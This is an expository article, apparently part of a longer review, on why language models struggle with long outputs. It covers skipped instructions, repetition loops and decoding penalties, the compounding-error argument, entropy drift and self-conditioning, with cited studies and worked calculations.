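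These are limits on what the software will accept, and a model may stop long before reaching them. Wan and Chen found this when they asked for long stories in a single call. Long outputs from the newest models are often not written in a single pass, since Anthropic lists thinking as always on for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

### Skipping parts of a long task

A text can reach the right length and still leave things out. In *LongWeave*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on seven tasks with answers that software or an AI judge could check. In one, the model must write a biography that includes every fact on a list. In others, it writes a sales report from a table, repairs Python code or puts shuffled paragraphs back in order. Each task comes in four versions, with target lengths from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

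| Model | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.9 | 59.3 | 52.9 | 42.3 |
| o3-mini | 62.1 | 56.1 | 43.0 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.4 | 56.2 | 49.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 50.3 | 37.7 | 25.0 |

*Average score out of 100 across the seven tasks.*

The best models' scores fell from a little over 60 at 1,000 tokens to around 40 or lower at 8,000. Xiao and colleagues combine the parts of each score with a harmonic mean, which penalizes uneven work. A report that covers 90% of the questions but answers only 10% of them correctly would score 18, whereas an ordinary average would give 50.

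The decline may not be due to length alone, because Xiao and colleagues also gave the model more material for longer tasks. An 8,000-token biography comes with far more facts than a 1,000-token one. Coverage is a percentage, so extra facts don't automatically lower it, but a model might miss a larger share of them because it has more to read, more to keep track of at once or more to write. The models tested also date from 2024 and early 2025.

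Xiao and colleagues then looked at what went wrong in 1,400 outputs from Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. In the largest group, 30.4% of the failures, the model followed the easy instructions and ignored the harder ones. In another 14.0% it departed from the instructions as the text went on, and in 12.7% it left out required facts. It invented facts in only 2.2%.

In 17.0% of the failures, the model never finished its working notes. It often copied so much of the input into them that it had too little of its allowance left for the answer. Notes can therefore cause a text to stop short, at least in a model of that size.

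VOLTBench has a related test in which certain sections must start with a given letter, contain a given word or follow a given theme. Most models met these requirements in tasks of up to 50 sections. In the 500-section version, 100 sections had such a requirement, and no model got more than 40 of them right. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 produced fewer correct sections when asked for 500 sections than when asked for 200. This looks worse than a fixed chance of missing each requirement would produce, though models that stop early or skip sections will miss many requirements because they never write those sections.

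### How a repetition loop sustains itself

In a repetition loop, a model writes the same words again and again, sometimes until it reaches the output limit. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave a model a text that repeats the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place". The probability of each word in the sentence quickly rose to near its maximum as the copies accumulated.

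Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, worked out how long such a loop should last. Suppose a sentence has already appeared k times, and let Q_j be the probability that the model completes another copy after j copies. The probability of at least m more copies is then

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more}) = Q_k \times Q_{k+1} \times \cdots \times Q_{k+m-1}$$

Each Q, the chance that the model writes another full copy of the sentence, is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. If a sentence has twelve tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, that chance is 0.9¹², or 28%, and the loop soon ends. At 0.99 per token the chance is 89%, and if it stayed there the model would write about eight more copies on average. At 0.999 per token it would write about 83.

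Chen and Wang measured these probabilities in eleven small open models by repeating sentences up to 200 times. By the end, the typical token had a probability of about 0.9975 in the model with the weakest effect, and higher in the others.

A model can be right to give another repetition a high probability, because a human text that has already repeated a line fifty times will probably repeat it again. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested this idea by training a model on a toy task in which one example in a thousand repeated in a fixed loop. Those few examples were enough to make the model less likely to escape a loop the longer the loop continued. Without them, the chance of escape stayed about the same.

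Other researchers attribute repetitive output more to the internal structure of the trained network than to repetition in its training text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out that nobody had compared the two explanations across a broad set of independently trained models.

On either account, repetition arises partly because the model generates from its own output, which doesn't contribute to the 2,000-word ceiling. The model writes the first few copies, perhaps by chance, and then predicts the next token from a text that contains them. A writer who could delete the second copy would make a third less likely.

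### Decoding rules that trap or free the model

A common decoding rule called top-p sampling makes loops harder to leave. It keeps only the most probable tokens, which together hold, say, 90% of the probability, and draws from those. If one token has a probability of at least 90%, it is the only one left, so the software always picks it. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. When every position in the repeated passage is locked, the loop can't end until the output reaches its length limit.

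With top-p set to 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the test passages were still locked in the last ten repetitions, depending on the model. Without top-p, none were. But keeping every token made little difference when Qwen3-4B wrote structured text, such as tables and lists. In 360 attempts, it looped to the 3,000-token limit 59 times with its recommended settings and 53 times at the same temperature without discarding any tokens. A tiny chance of escape at each step often isn't enough to end a loop within 3,000 tokens. Raising the temperature to 1 cut the number of loops to 24.

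Software can also lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A penalty of fixed size only raises the probability at which the loop locks. For example, subtracting 3 from a token's score raises it from 0.9 to 0.9945, and many repeated tokens have probabilities higher than that. A penalty that grows with each repetition will eventually break the loop.

Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, describe a widely used rule of this kind, called DRY. Its penalty depends on M, the number of tokens before the current one that match an earlier passage. With the default settings, for matches of at least two tokens, it is

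$$0.8 \times 1.75^{\,M-2}$$

DRY's penalty is 4.3 for a match of five tokens and 70 for a match of ten. DRY restarts its count at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk to protect formatting, but Chen and Wang found that this lets some repetition through. If Ruth answers "Just after midnight, sir," over and over, the quotation marks limit each match to about five tokens, so the penalty never gets large. In their tests, 61% of locked passages stayed locked when the longest stretch between such marks was six tokens, compared with 0.2% when it was eight.

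Chen and Wang closed the gap with a rule that counts how many times the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens and triples the penalty with each recurrence. In 1,800 structured texts from five models, loops that ran to the limit fell from 150 with DRY alone to none with both rules.

Repetition penalties have drawbacks, because good writing also contains repetition. DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, since a derivation has to reuse its expressions. When a user asked for exact repetition, the success rate fell from above 90% to about 10%. Replacing DRY's length rule with the new count kept mathematics accuracy at its normal level, and one text in 1,800 still looped until it reached the limit.

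Exact loops are probably a minor problem for novels. With recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped in none of its texts from prose prompts and 21% of those from structured prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 7% and 16%. A detective story is more likely to repeat an earlier scene in different words, as with the inspector's questions about the theatre. A rule that matches tokens won't detect this kind of repetition.

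## The argument that small errors must compound

The best-known argument that long generated text has to go wrong comes from the neural network researcher Yann LeCun. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that each new token has some probability of taking the text "out of the set of reasonable answers". If these errors are independent, which he called "a very strong assumption", the chance of staying inside the set falls exponentially as the text gets longer.

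LeCun had earlier put the argument on a slide for a New York University seminar. According to PPC Land's *LeCun Calls Auto Regressive LLMs Doomed at NYU Seminar*, the slide gave (1 − e)^n as the probability that an n-token answer is correct, where e is the chance of an error at each token.

### From one token to ten thousand

If the first token is correct with probability 1 − e, and the second is too, both are correct with probability (1 − e)². Continuing to the end of the text gives

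$$P(\text{no errors in } n \text{ tokens}) = (1-e)^n \approx \exp(-en)$$

With e = 0.001, a model gets 999 out of 1,000 tokens right on average. Its chance of writing 1,000 tokens without an error is 37%. For 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words, the chance is one in 22,000.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses the same decay as a half-life. The chance of an error-free text halves about every 70 tokens when e is 1%, and about every 700 tokens when e is 0.1%. Better training can lengthen the half-life, but the decay remains exponential.

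Miranda also lists the formula's assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. Independence is a stronger condition than the formula needs. Suppose e is the chance of an error at a token when everything before it is correct. The chain rule then makes the multiplication exact, even if one error would cause many more, because the text has already failed at the first error. The formula only requires e to be the same at every position.

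In the interview, LeCun then said that the chance of a "nonsensical" answer grows exponentially with length. This doesn't follow, because the formula gives the chance that a text contains no errors, and a text with one error is rarely nonsense.

### Tokens that matter more than others

When Ruth tells the inspector that Tom came home "just after midnight", the word "midnight" affects the rest of the mystery. The spoons she goes back to polishing could be forks. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build this difference into the formula by giving the two kinds of token separate error rates:

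$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k \,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Here k is the number of key tokens, whose correctness depends on distant parts of the text or on general knowledge. Arbuzov and colleagues cite Fang and colleagues (2024), who found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context. The rest depend mostly on grammar and nearby words, and Arbuzov and colleagues expect the error rate on these tokens to approach zero as the text gets longer.

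Suppose a text of 10,000 tokens contains 100 key decisions, each with an error rate of 0.002, and no other token can do any harm. The chance of success is then 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 0.82, compared with 0.00005 before, because the expected number of errors per text falls from 10 to 0.2. This improvement depends heavily on the other 9,900 tokens being harmless. If each had even a 0.0001 chance of ruining the text, the chance of success would drop from 0.82 to 0.30.

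Whether the chance of success decays exponentially depends on how k grows with the length n. Arbuzov and colleagues describe three possibilities. If k grows like the logarithm of n, the chance of success falls only as a power of n. If k grows like the square root of n, it falls faster, but still more slowly than exponentially. If k stops growing, because even a long book depends on a limited number of decisions, extra length does not lower the chance of success any further.

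The 9% figure doesn't support any of these. If key tokens are a fixed share of the text, k grows in proportion to length, so the chance of success still decays exponentially, only more slowly. Nine percent of 10,000 tokens is 900 key tokens, which at an error rate of 0.002 gives a 16.5% chance of success. At 100,000 tokens the chance is practically zero. The plot of a detective story may well have a limited number of decisions that matter, but counting tokens that depend on distant context doesn't test that.

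Arbuzov and colleagues call their framework "a synthesis, not a derivation". Nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so the framework shows that slower decay is possible but not that it happens.

### Does one error lead to another?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested this directly in prose. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people and checked each factual statement against Wikipedia and Google. About 94.5% of the statements were correct in 100-word biographies, compared with 90.5% in 500-word ones.

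Longer texts were therefore less accurate, but earlier errors were not the main reason. A false statement made the next one only slightly more likely to be false (a correlation of about 0.1), and the effect disappeared after that. Zhao and colleagues also replaced a fact in the first sentence, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, with a false one and had the model continue. Accuracy in the second sentence fell from 92.0% to 91.5%. Across all the sentences after the first, accuracy was higher with the false opening (91.2%) than with the original (90.8%).

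They attribute most of the decline to the model using up the facts it knows best, because accuracy fell more when it kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several. This explanation doesn't apply to a novelist, who invents the facts of a story, but a wrong alibi is also harder to ignore than a wrong birth date.

The biographies show that the formula is a poor measure of quality. Each contained about 60 facts after the first sentence, and 91% of those facts were correct. If errors were independent, only about three biographies in 1,000 would be free of them. Under the formula, the other 997 would count as failures, although about nine in ten of their facts would be correct.

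### Tasks where accuracy falls faster than the formula predicts

In some tasks, models do worse than the formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on simple, repetitive tasks with a single correct answer. One task was to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, so that ADBAA becomes BACBB in an alphabet of four letters. Another was to add two long numbers. The models had no tools, and an answer counted as correct only if every letter or digit was right. For most lengths, the study used 100 problems, ten to a prompt.

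| Model | Replacing letters | Adding numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 167 | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 |

*Number of letters (in a 13-letter alphabet) or digits at which half the answers are completely correct.*

Hou and colleagues call this length the accuracy cliff. It ranged from 7 to 344 across 19 combinations of model and task, and in all 19 accuracy fell more steeply than a constant error rate allows. They fitted the results with

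$$P(\text{all correct}) = \exp(-\beta_0 N \alpha^{N-1})$$

where N is the length, β₀ is a basic error rate and α measures how much the rate rises with length. If α is 1, the ordinary exponential returns. The fitted values ran from 1.003 to 1.10, which is enough to matter over many steps. At twice the cliff length, a constant error rate would leave 25% of answers correct. The fitted formula gives 18% for the most gradual of the 19 curves and almost zero for the steepest. Other formulas with two parameters fit about as well, so the data establish the steep fall but not its exact shape.

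Hou and colleagues conclude that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. That may be right, but the scores alone can't show it. One wrong letter makes an answer wrong, so any further errors it causes can't lower the score. The chance of the first error must rise with length, but this could happen simply because a longer string is harder to keep track of. The texts were far too short to fill a context window, and Hou and colleagues do not determine the mechanism.

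Their most useful result for long writing is that splitting a task can improve accuracy. If the error rate were constant, doing a task in two halves would not help, because the halves' chances of success multiply to give the same chance as doing the whole task at once. But splitting did help Gemini 2.5 Pro multiply strings of symbols from quantum physics. Its accuracy dropped sharply at about 80 symbols when it did the whole task at once, at 136 when it worked on two separate pieces, and at 155 with three.

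These models date from 2025, and some reason before answering. Stories also don't seem to follow the same pattern. In ConStory-Bench, the rate of contradictions stayed roughly constant up to 10,000 words.

### Errors that a text can absorb

A wrong step in an argument may not make the conclusion wrong, unlike a wrong letter in a copied string, which stays wrong. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had solved correctly. They altered one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. It reached a wrong answer in 27.8% of cases overall, with rates of 3.9% for school mathematics, 22.3% for general knowledge and 40.9% for a set of hard reasoning problems.

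In the remaining cases, the model either corrected the altered step or ignored it. In school mathematics it almost always ignored the step. On harder problems it relied more on what it had written, so a false step was more dangerous. A plot is probably like the harder problems, because the model can only get a fact such as who had the spare key from the text.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports some recovery from inserted errors in every model tested, from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, though all except DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. Inserted errors may be unusually easy to catch because the model didn't generate them. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) found that four small open models mostly failed to detect their own mistakes while writing. Even when the mistake had been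 located, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

Even imperfect recovery changes the mathematics. Miranda suggests replacing the formula with a process that has two states, on track and off track. If a text leaves the track with probability e at each token and returns with probability r, its chance of being on track after many tokens settles at

$$\frac{r}{e+r}$$

If e is again 0.001 and recovery takes 100 tokens on average, then r = 0.01 and the text is on track 91% of the time, however long it gets. Miranda proposes this as a hypothesis to test, mainly for systems with a program that checks the output. Bachmann and Nagarajan also point out that a program that can detect an error and go back could prevent compounding. Text written in a single pass can return to a sensible course, but it still contains the mistake.

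How much this matters in a story depends on the mistake. An odd word usually affects nothing that follows. If the model gives the inspector a limp for no reason, it can explain the limp in a later chapter as an old war wound, and readers will assume the author planned it. The model can also repair Ruth's answer that she was asleep by ten by having her admit later that she lied. Something the narrator states as fact is harder to take back.

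Other mistakes can't be repaired by adding text. If chapter three mentions in passing that Tom killed his uncle, no later sentence can make the reader forget it. The model could still turn the book into a good story about how the inspector catches him, but it would no longer be the mystery the user requested.

### The missing correct answer

Bachmann and Nagarajan's version of the formula assumes that exactly one response is correct. This suits addition but not fiction, where thousands of different second sentences could lead to a good novel. LeCun's version is broader because it refers to a *set* of reasonable answers, but it raises the question of when a text has left that set.

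One definition counts a token as an error only if no good ending is possible after it. Such errors can't be repaired, so the formula holds as long as their rate is constant. But very few tokens in a novel are that destructive, so e must be tiny. A second definition counts every false detail, clumsy phrase and contradiction. An error rate of 0.001 is then easy to believe, but most of these errors do not ruin the text. The argument is alarming only if it assumes that errors are as frequent as under the second definition and as permanent as under the first.

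### Theorems about length

Some researchers have tried to derive a limit on length in other ways. Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, starts from a model's "decision advantage", ρ, which is the probability of the correct conclusion minus the probability of its opposite. Liao's theorem has this advantage shrinking by at least a factor η at every step, where η is less than 1. Below some threshold τ, the reasoning is no longer reliable, which gives a critical length of

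$$L^* = \frac{\ln(\rho_0/\tau)}{-\ln \eta}$$

If the advantage starts at 0.9, the threshold is 0.1 and η is 0.99, the limit is about 219 steps. Liao's remedy is to divide the reasoning into segments shorter than this.

The theorem assumes the shrinkage instead of deriving it, as Liao acknowledges, and the assumption is doubtful for language models. Two texts that differ at token 50 still differ at token 5,000, because the earlier tokens remain in the context window. The difference may affect the network's output less and less, but only an experiment could show that. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) allows for both shrinkage and growth by multiplying each error by a factor for how strongly later steps respond to it. Errors die out if the factors are below one and can grow if they are above one.

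A different line of work asks whether training produces models that get worse with length. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, build on a result by Foster and colleagues (2024) for the case in which one of the candidate models matches the true distribution of texts exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, training then finds a model whose error satisfies

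$$D^2 \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}$$

D² measures how far the model's distribution over whole texts is from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 2. |Π| is the number of candidate models, and m is the number of training texts. The length of the texts does not appear in the bound, so in this case small errors need not compound.

Real models are unlikely to match human writing exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when no candidate model does, any method that adds up a separate loss for each token can, in the worst case, end with an error about H times that of the best candidate, where H is the length of the text. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues reduce the factor to about √H for a simple class of models in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026). For 10,000 tokens, that is a factor of roughly 100 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. They also prove, under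 a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no fast method that picks a model from the same class can do better in general. With unlimited computing time, the factor need not grow with length.

An example from Jiang and colleagues shows where the extra error comes from. A model has one adjustable setting, between 0 and 1. Most prompts call for a series of fair coin flips, but one prompt in H calls for a series of H ones. At 0, the model handles all the ordinary prompts perfectly and fails only on the rare one. Training sets it to 1 instead, because the rare answer adds a large penalty at each of its H tokens. This raises the probability of each correct token in the rare answer from 0.5 to 0.73, which is still too low to get a long answer right, and it biases all the ordinary coin flips. The damage comes from training, not from the model reading its own mistakes, and would occur even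 with unlimited data.

### What survives of the argument

LeCun now emphasizes limitations other than compounding error. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he lists three: language models try to predict unpredictable details, they lack a model of the world to plan with, and they fail on unusual questions that training didn't cover. He also says that systems that generate many candidates and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs", so an argument about pure LLMs doesn't automatically apply to them.

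The formula still implies that a model writing in a single pass must rarely make errors that nothing later can fix. Doubling the length of a text means halving the rate of such errors to keep the same chance of avoiding them all. For a 90% chance over 10,000 tokens, a model can average at most one per 95,000 tokens or so. For a novel of 130,000 tokens, the limit is one in about 1.2 million. These figures assume a steady rate. If a model errs more often after reading its own mistakes, which researchers call self-conditioning, the rate would have to start even lower.

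## Drift when a model reads its own output

A language model's initial training uses text from other sources, mostly people, but when the model writes a novel, most of the text it reads is its own. By chapter ten of the mystery about Edmund Vane, the user's request may fill a few hundred tokens of the context window, while the model's chapters fill tens of thousands.

When a model reads its own output as it writes, the text may gradually stop resembling the training data, so the model's predictions get worse. The text may also contain mistakes, and a model that is good at continuing a text may continue the mistakes too.

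### Exposure bias

Under teacher forcing, a mistake affects only one token. If a novel says "The study door was locked" and the network predicts "open" instead of "locked", it still uses the author's sentence to predict the next token.

Every token the model draws stays in the text. Exposure bias concerns tokens that few human authors would have chosen at that point. After such a token, the context is slightly unlike the training data, so the next prediction is probably a little worse. This makes another odd token more likely, which takes the text further from human writing. A sentence like "The study door was open" in a locked-room mystery is a different problem, because it ruins the puzzle but is ordinary English that the model can easily continue.

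A perfect predictor would not have this problem. Real models can have a low average penalty on human text and still predict badly after passages that people rarely write, because those passages barely affect the average.

### Entropy calibration

To detect this kind of drift, it helps to have a quantity that should be the same for human text and the model's own text. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, compared a model's log loss with its entropy. Both are averages of the per-token penalty from training. Log loss is the average over human text, and entropy is the average over text that the model generates:

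$$L_t = \mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}\left[-\log \hat p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right] \qquad H_t = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model's text}}\left[-\log \hat p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here t is the position in the text and p̂ is the model's probability. A model is calibrated in this sense if the two averages are equal. If its log loss on human text is 3 bits per token, predicting each token is about as hard for it as choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The entropy of its own text should then also be 3 bits per token. If the entropy rises to 4 bits, equivalent to a choice among sixteen tokens, the text has become less predictable than the human writing it should resemble. Text with too much entropy tends to look incoherent, and text with too little tends to repeat itself.

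Braverman and colleagues found that the effective number of choices for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on the model's own long texts. For three other models of the time, the number was 23% to 66% higher on the model's own text.

### Why the gap can grow with length

Braverman and colleagues also proved a limit on how far entropy and log loss can separate. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, state it in a simpler form. Let ε be the model's divergence from real text, which is the extra log loss per token that it has compared with a perfect predictor. At step t, the entropy can then differ from the log loss by as much as

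$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$$

The limit grows because small differences add up. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time is hard to tell from a fair one after ten flips. After 10,000 flips, it will show about 5,100 heads, and a fair coin rarely shows that many. Similarly, a model's first few words may be nearly indistinguishable from a person's, but the total divergence after t tokens is about εt. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits the change in the average of any bounded quantity to an amount proportional to the square root of the total divergence.

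If ε is 0.01, the limit is about 1 at 100 tokens, 3.2 at 1,000 and 10 at 10,000. The simpler form leaves out a constant and a factor for the size of the vocabulary. In the original version, the limit for the average entropy of a text of T tokens is

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\ln M + \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right)$$

where M is the number of possible tokens. The highest entropy that any choice among M tokens can have is ln M. With ε at 0.01, the limit passes that value before the text is 50 tokens long, so after that it rules out nothing. It is a worst case, and real models may stay far below it. The theorem means that a low log loss on human text can't guarantee stable writing, and only measurements can show whether a model drifts.

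### Entropy in base models

Cao and colleagues made these measurements on 19 base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Base models have had only the initial training on general text and no tuning as assistants.

The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit writing forum and solutions to programming problems. Each continuation started from 128 tokens of human text, plus the story prompt or programming problem if there was one, and could be up to 1,024 tokens long. There were 5,000 examples per dataset.

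The models' log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly from the beginning of a passage to the end, but entropy on their own text rose with length in every model family and on all three datasets. It rose at similar rates in large and small models for articles and stories, but more slowly in the larger models for code.

To compare model sizes, Cao and colleagues subtracted average log loss from average entropy and fitted a power law to the difference, error ∝ N^s, where N is the number of parameters. An exponent of −1 would mean a model ten times as large has a tenth of the error, and an exponent of 0 would mean size makes no difference. The fitted exponents averaged around −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code.

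### Rare tokens

A simplified model by Cao and colleagues may explain the difference between prose and code. In the model, a program learns by counting m training tokens. Token frequencies follow a power law, so the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^a. The program writes by drawing at random from the tokens it saw in training. Once it draws a token that appeared only once in training, it draws all later tokens from a much more random distribution.

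In a real model, the equivalent might be an unusual make of lock that appeared in a single training text. After naming the lock, the model has little training data from which to predict the next sentence. If that sentence is confused, the model has an even worse basis for predicting the one after it.

For large m, the chance of drawing such a token at any step is proportional to

$$m^{1/a - 1}$$

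When a is close to 1, more data hardly helps, because it keeps introducing tokens that appear only once. When a is 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, so a thousand times as much data cuts the chance to a tenth. If each text has a chance q of derailing at each step, the share that have derailed by step t is 1 − (1 − q)^t, which is LeCun's formula. Average entropy rises with that share.

Cao and colleagues measured a from word frequencies in each dataset and compared the predicted exponents with the fitted ones.

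| Dataset | a | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

With an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error to a tenth would take 10^10 times as much data. The newer families do somewhat better on prose, but with an exponent of −0.13 they would still need about 50 million times as much. At that exponent, going from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the range that Cao and colleagues tested, would still roughly halve the error.

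The match between prediction and measurement is encouraging, but it rests on only three datasets, two of which have similar word frequencies. The experiments also varied model size, while the theory concerns the amount of data, so the comparison assumes that the two grow together. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families improved because their training data changed, but most developers don't publish the details of that data. The program in the theory also never recovers from a rare token, whereas a real model might.

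### Lower temperature, truncation and instruction tuning

Chat assistants don't usually drift into gibberish after 700 words because their developers suppress unlikely tokens, for example by lowering the temperature. In Jurafsky and Martin's example of "So long and thanks for", suppose human writers choose each of the four possible next words exactly as often as the model predicts. At a temperature of 1, the model's entropy and log loss are then both 1.21, using natural logarithms. At 0.5, entropy falls to 0.94, but log loss rises to 1.32 because the model now gives the rarest word, "that", too little probability.

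Truncation works more abruptly. Top-p sampling with p at 0.9 keeps "all", "the" and "your", which together have 92% of the probability, and never picks "that", so the model can't write some sentences that people write. Cao and colleagues therefore measure diversity by log loss, which is low only if the model gives reasonable probability to the whole range of things people write.

They tested temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8 and instruction-tuned versions of the models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Every change lowered entropy and raised log loss. The temperature that made the two equal was similar for small and large models, which fits the finding that size barely affects drift in prose. Instruction tuning left the largest models with too little entropy.

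These results explain how a base model can drift while a chatbot built from it writes fluently for pages. The chatbot still has the tendency to drift, but lower temperature, truncation or tuning keeps it from producing the tokens that would trigger drift. These methods also reduce variety, which may matter a lot in fiction. A detective story needs odd details that make sense only later, like the stolen boot in *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, and suppressing improbable tokens may remove some of them.

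Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that entropy per token usually falls as a text gets longer, in both base and tuned models, which seems to contradict Cao and colleagues. Both studies used Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the difference. However, Yang and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.9, which cuts off rare tokens. If those tokens cause the rise in entropy that Cao and colleagues found, removing them could reverse it, but nobody has compared the two sampling methods on the same prompts.

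Yang and colleagues also found that tuning reduced the effective number of choices per token by a factor of two to five. In some cases, tuning cut the number at the start of a response from 12 to 1.2, which made the next token nearly certain. A novel by such a model is more likely to become predictable than incoherent. Neither study shows how long that takes, since Cao and colleagues' samples ended after about 770 words.

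### Looking ahead to future entropy

The loss of variety may be avoidable. Braverman and colleagues showed that applying a temperature to the probabilities of whole texts, instead of single tokens, calibrates a model without raising its log loss. But this requires summing the probabilities of every possible text. Cao and colleagues instead estimated how uncertain the rest of the text would be after each candidate token. They proved that this procedure preserves log loss if another model can learn to make those estimates accurately. The procedure is still impractical because it needs a separate estimator for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

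Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, turned a similar idea into a working method called EPIC. It looks k tokens ahead and adjusts each candidate's probability according to

$$q_\alpha(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \, e^{-\alpha H_k(x_t)}$$

H_k is the expected entropy of the next k tokens if the model picks candidate x_t, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose two words each have a probability of 50%, but the expected entropy is 20 after one and 30 after the other. With α at 0.05, the correction changes their probabilities to 62% and 38%. An unlikely word can remain a candidate after this correction if the expected entropy after it is low, whereas truncation would remove it.

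EPIC saves time by estimating future entropy only for the few candidates that could still be chosen. Ahmed and Singh report that AI judges preferred its creative writing and news summaries to those from standard decoding methods, and that the creative writing was more diverse. EPIC also did better on school mathematics. All these tasks involve fairly short texts. The method gives the model limited lookahead, since it estimates how uncertain the coming text will be but not whether that text will explain the missing key.

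### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Entropy describes word choice, and it can rise without any factual mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues studied mistakes directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), using a task in which every step has one correct answer.

The model receives a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model has to add its value to a running total. If "apple" is worth 12 and "grape" is worth −30, the correct answers are 12 and then −18. The user supplies the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (which word to look up next), so the test measures only how reliably the model carries out the plan.

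Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But within 15 turns, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right value to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline doesn't come from counting earlier errors again.

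The drop in accuracy had two likely causes, the growing length of the conversation and the mistakes in it. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With only correct answers in the history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length explains some of the drop. This effect was smaller in larger models, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, had almost perfect accuracy. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy fell further, even in these three.

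Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. In exposure bias, the model predicts badly because the context is unfamiliar, whereas in self-conditioning it may be predicting well. If a worksheet contains twenty wrong sums, the twenty-first is probably wrong too, and a good predictor of worksheets should expect that. This would explain why the effect persists in larger models.

In a related experiment, *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) put either "Yes" or "No" into the conversation as a model's answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and then asked a different question about chess. The one-word answer shifted the later answer in 22 open models. Armstrong traced most of the shift to a single pattern in the network's internal values, and removing that pattern left at most 17% of the effect. The inserted answers weren't necessarily mistakes, so the experiment suggests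 a possible mechanism for self-conditioning but doesn't establish one.

### What thinking changes

When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models write working notes before each answer, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is that developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy for exposure bias in 2015, because a model that trains on its own output can learn to correct its mistakes. The other is that the software removed the notes from earlier turns, so the model started each turn afresh. The notes that Sinha's team inspected didn't refer to previous answers.

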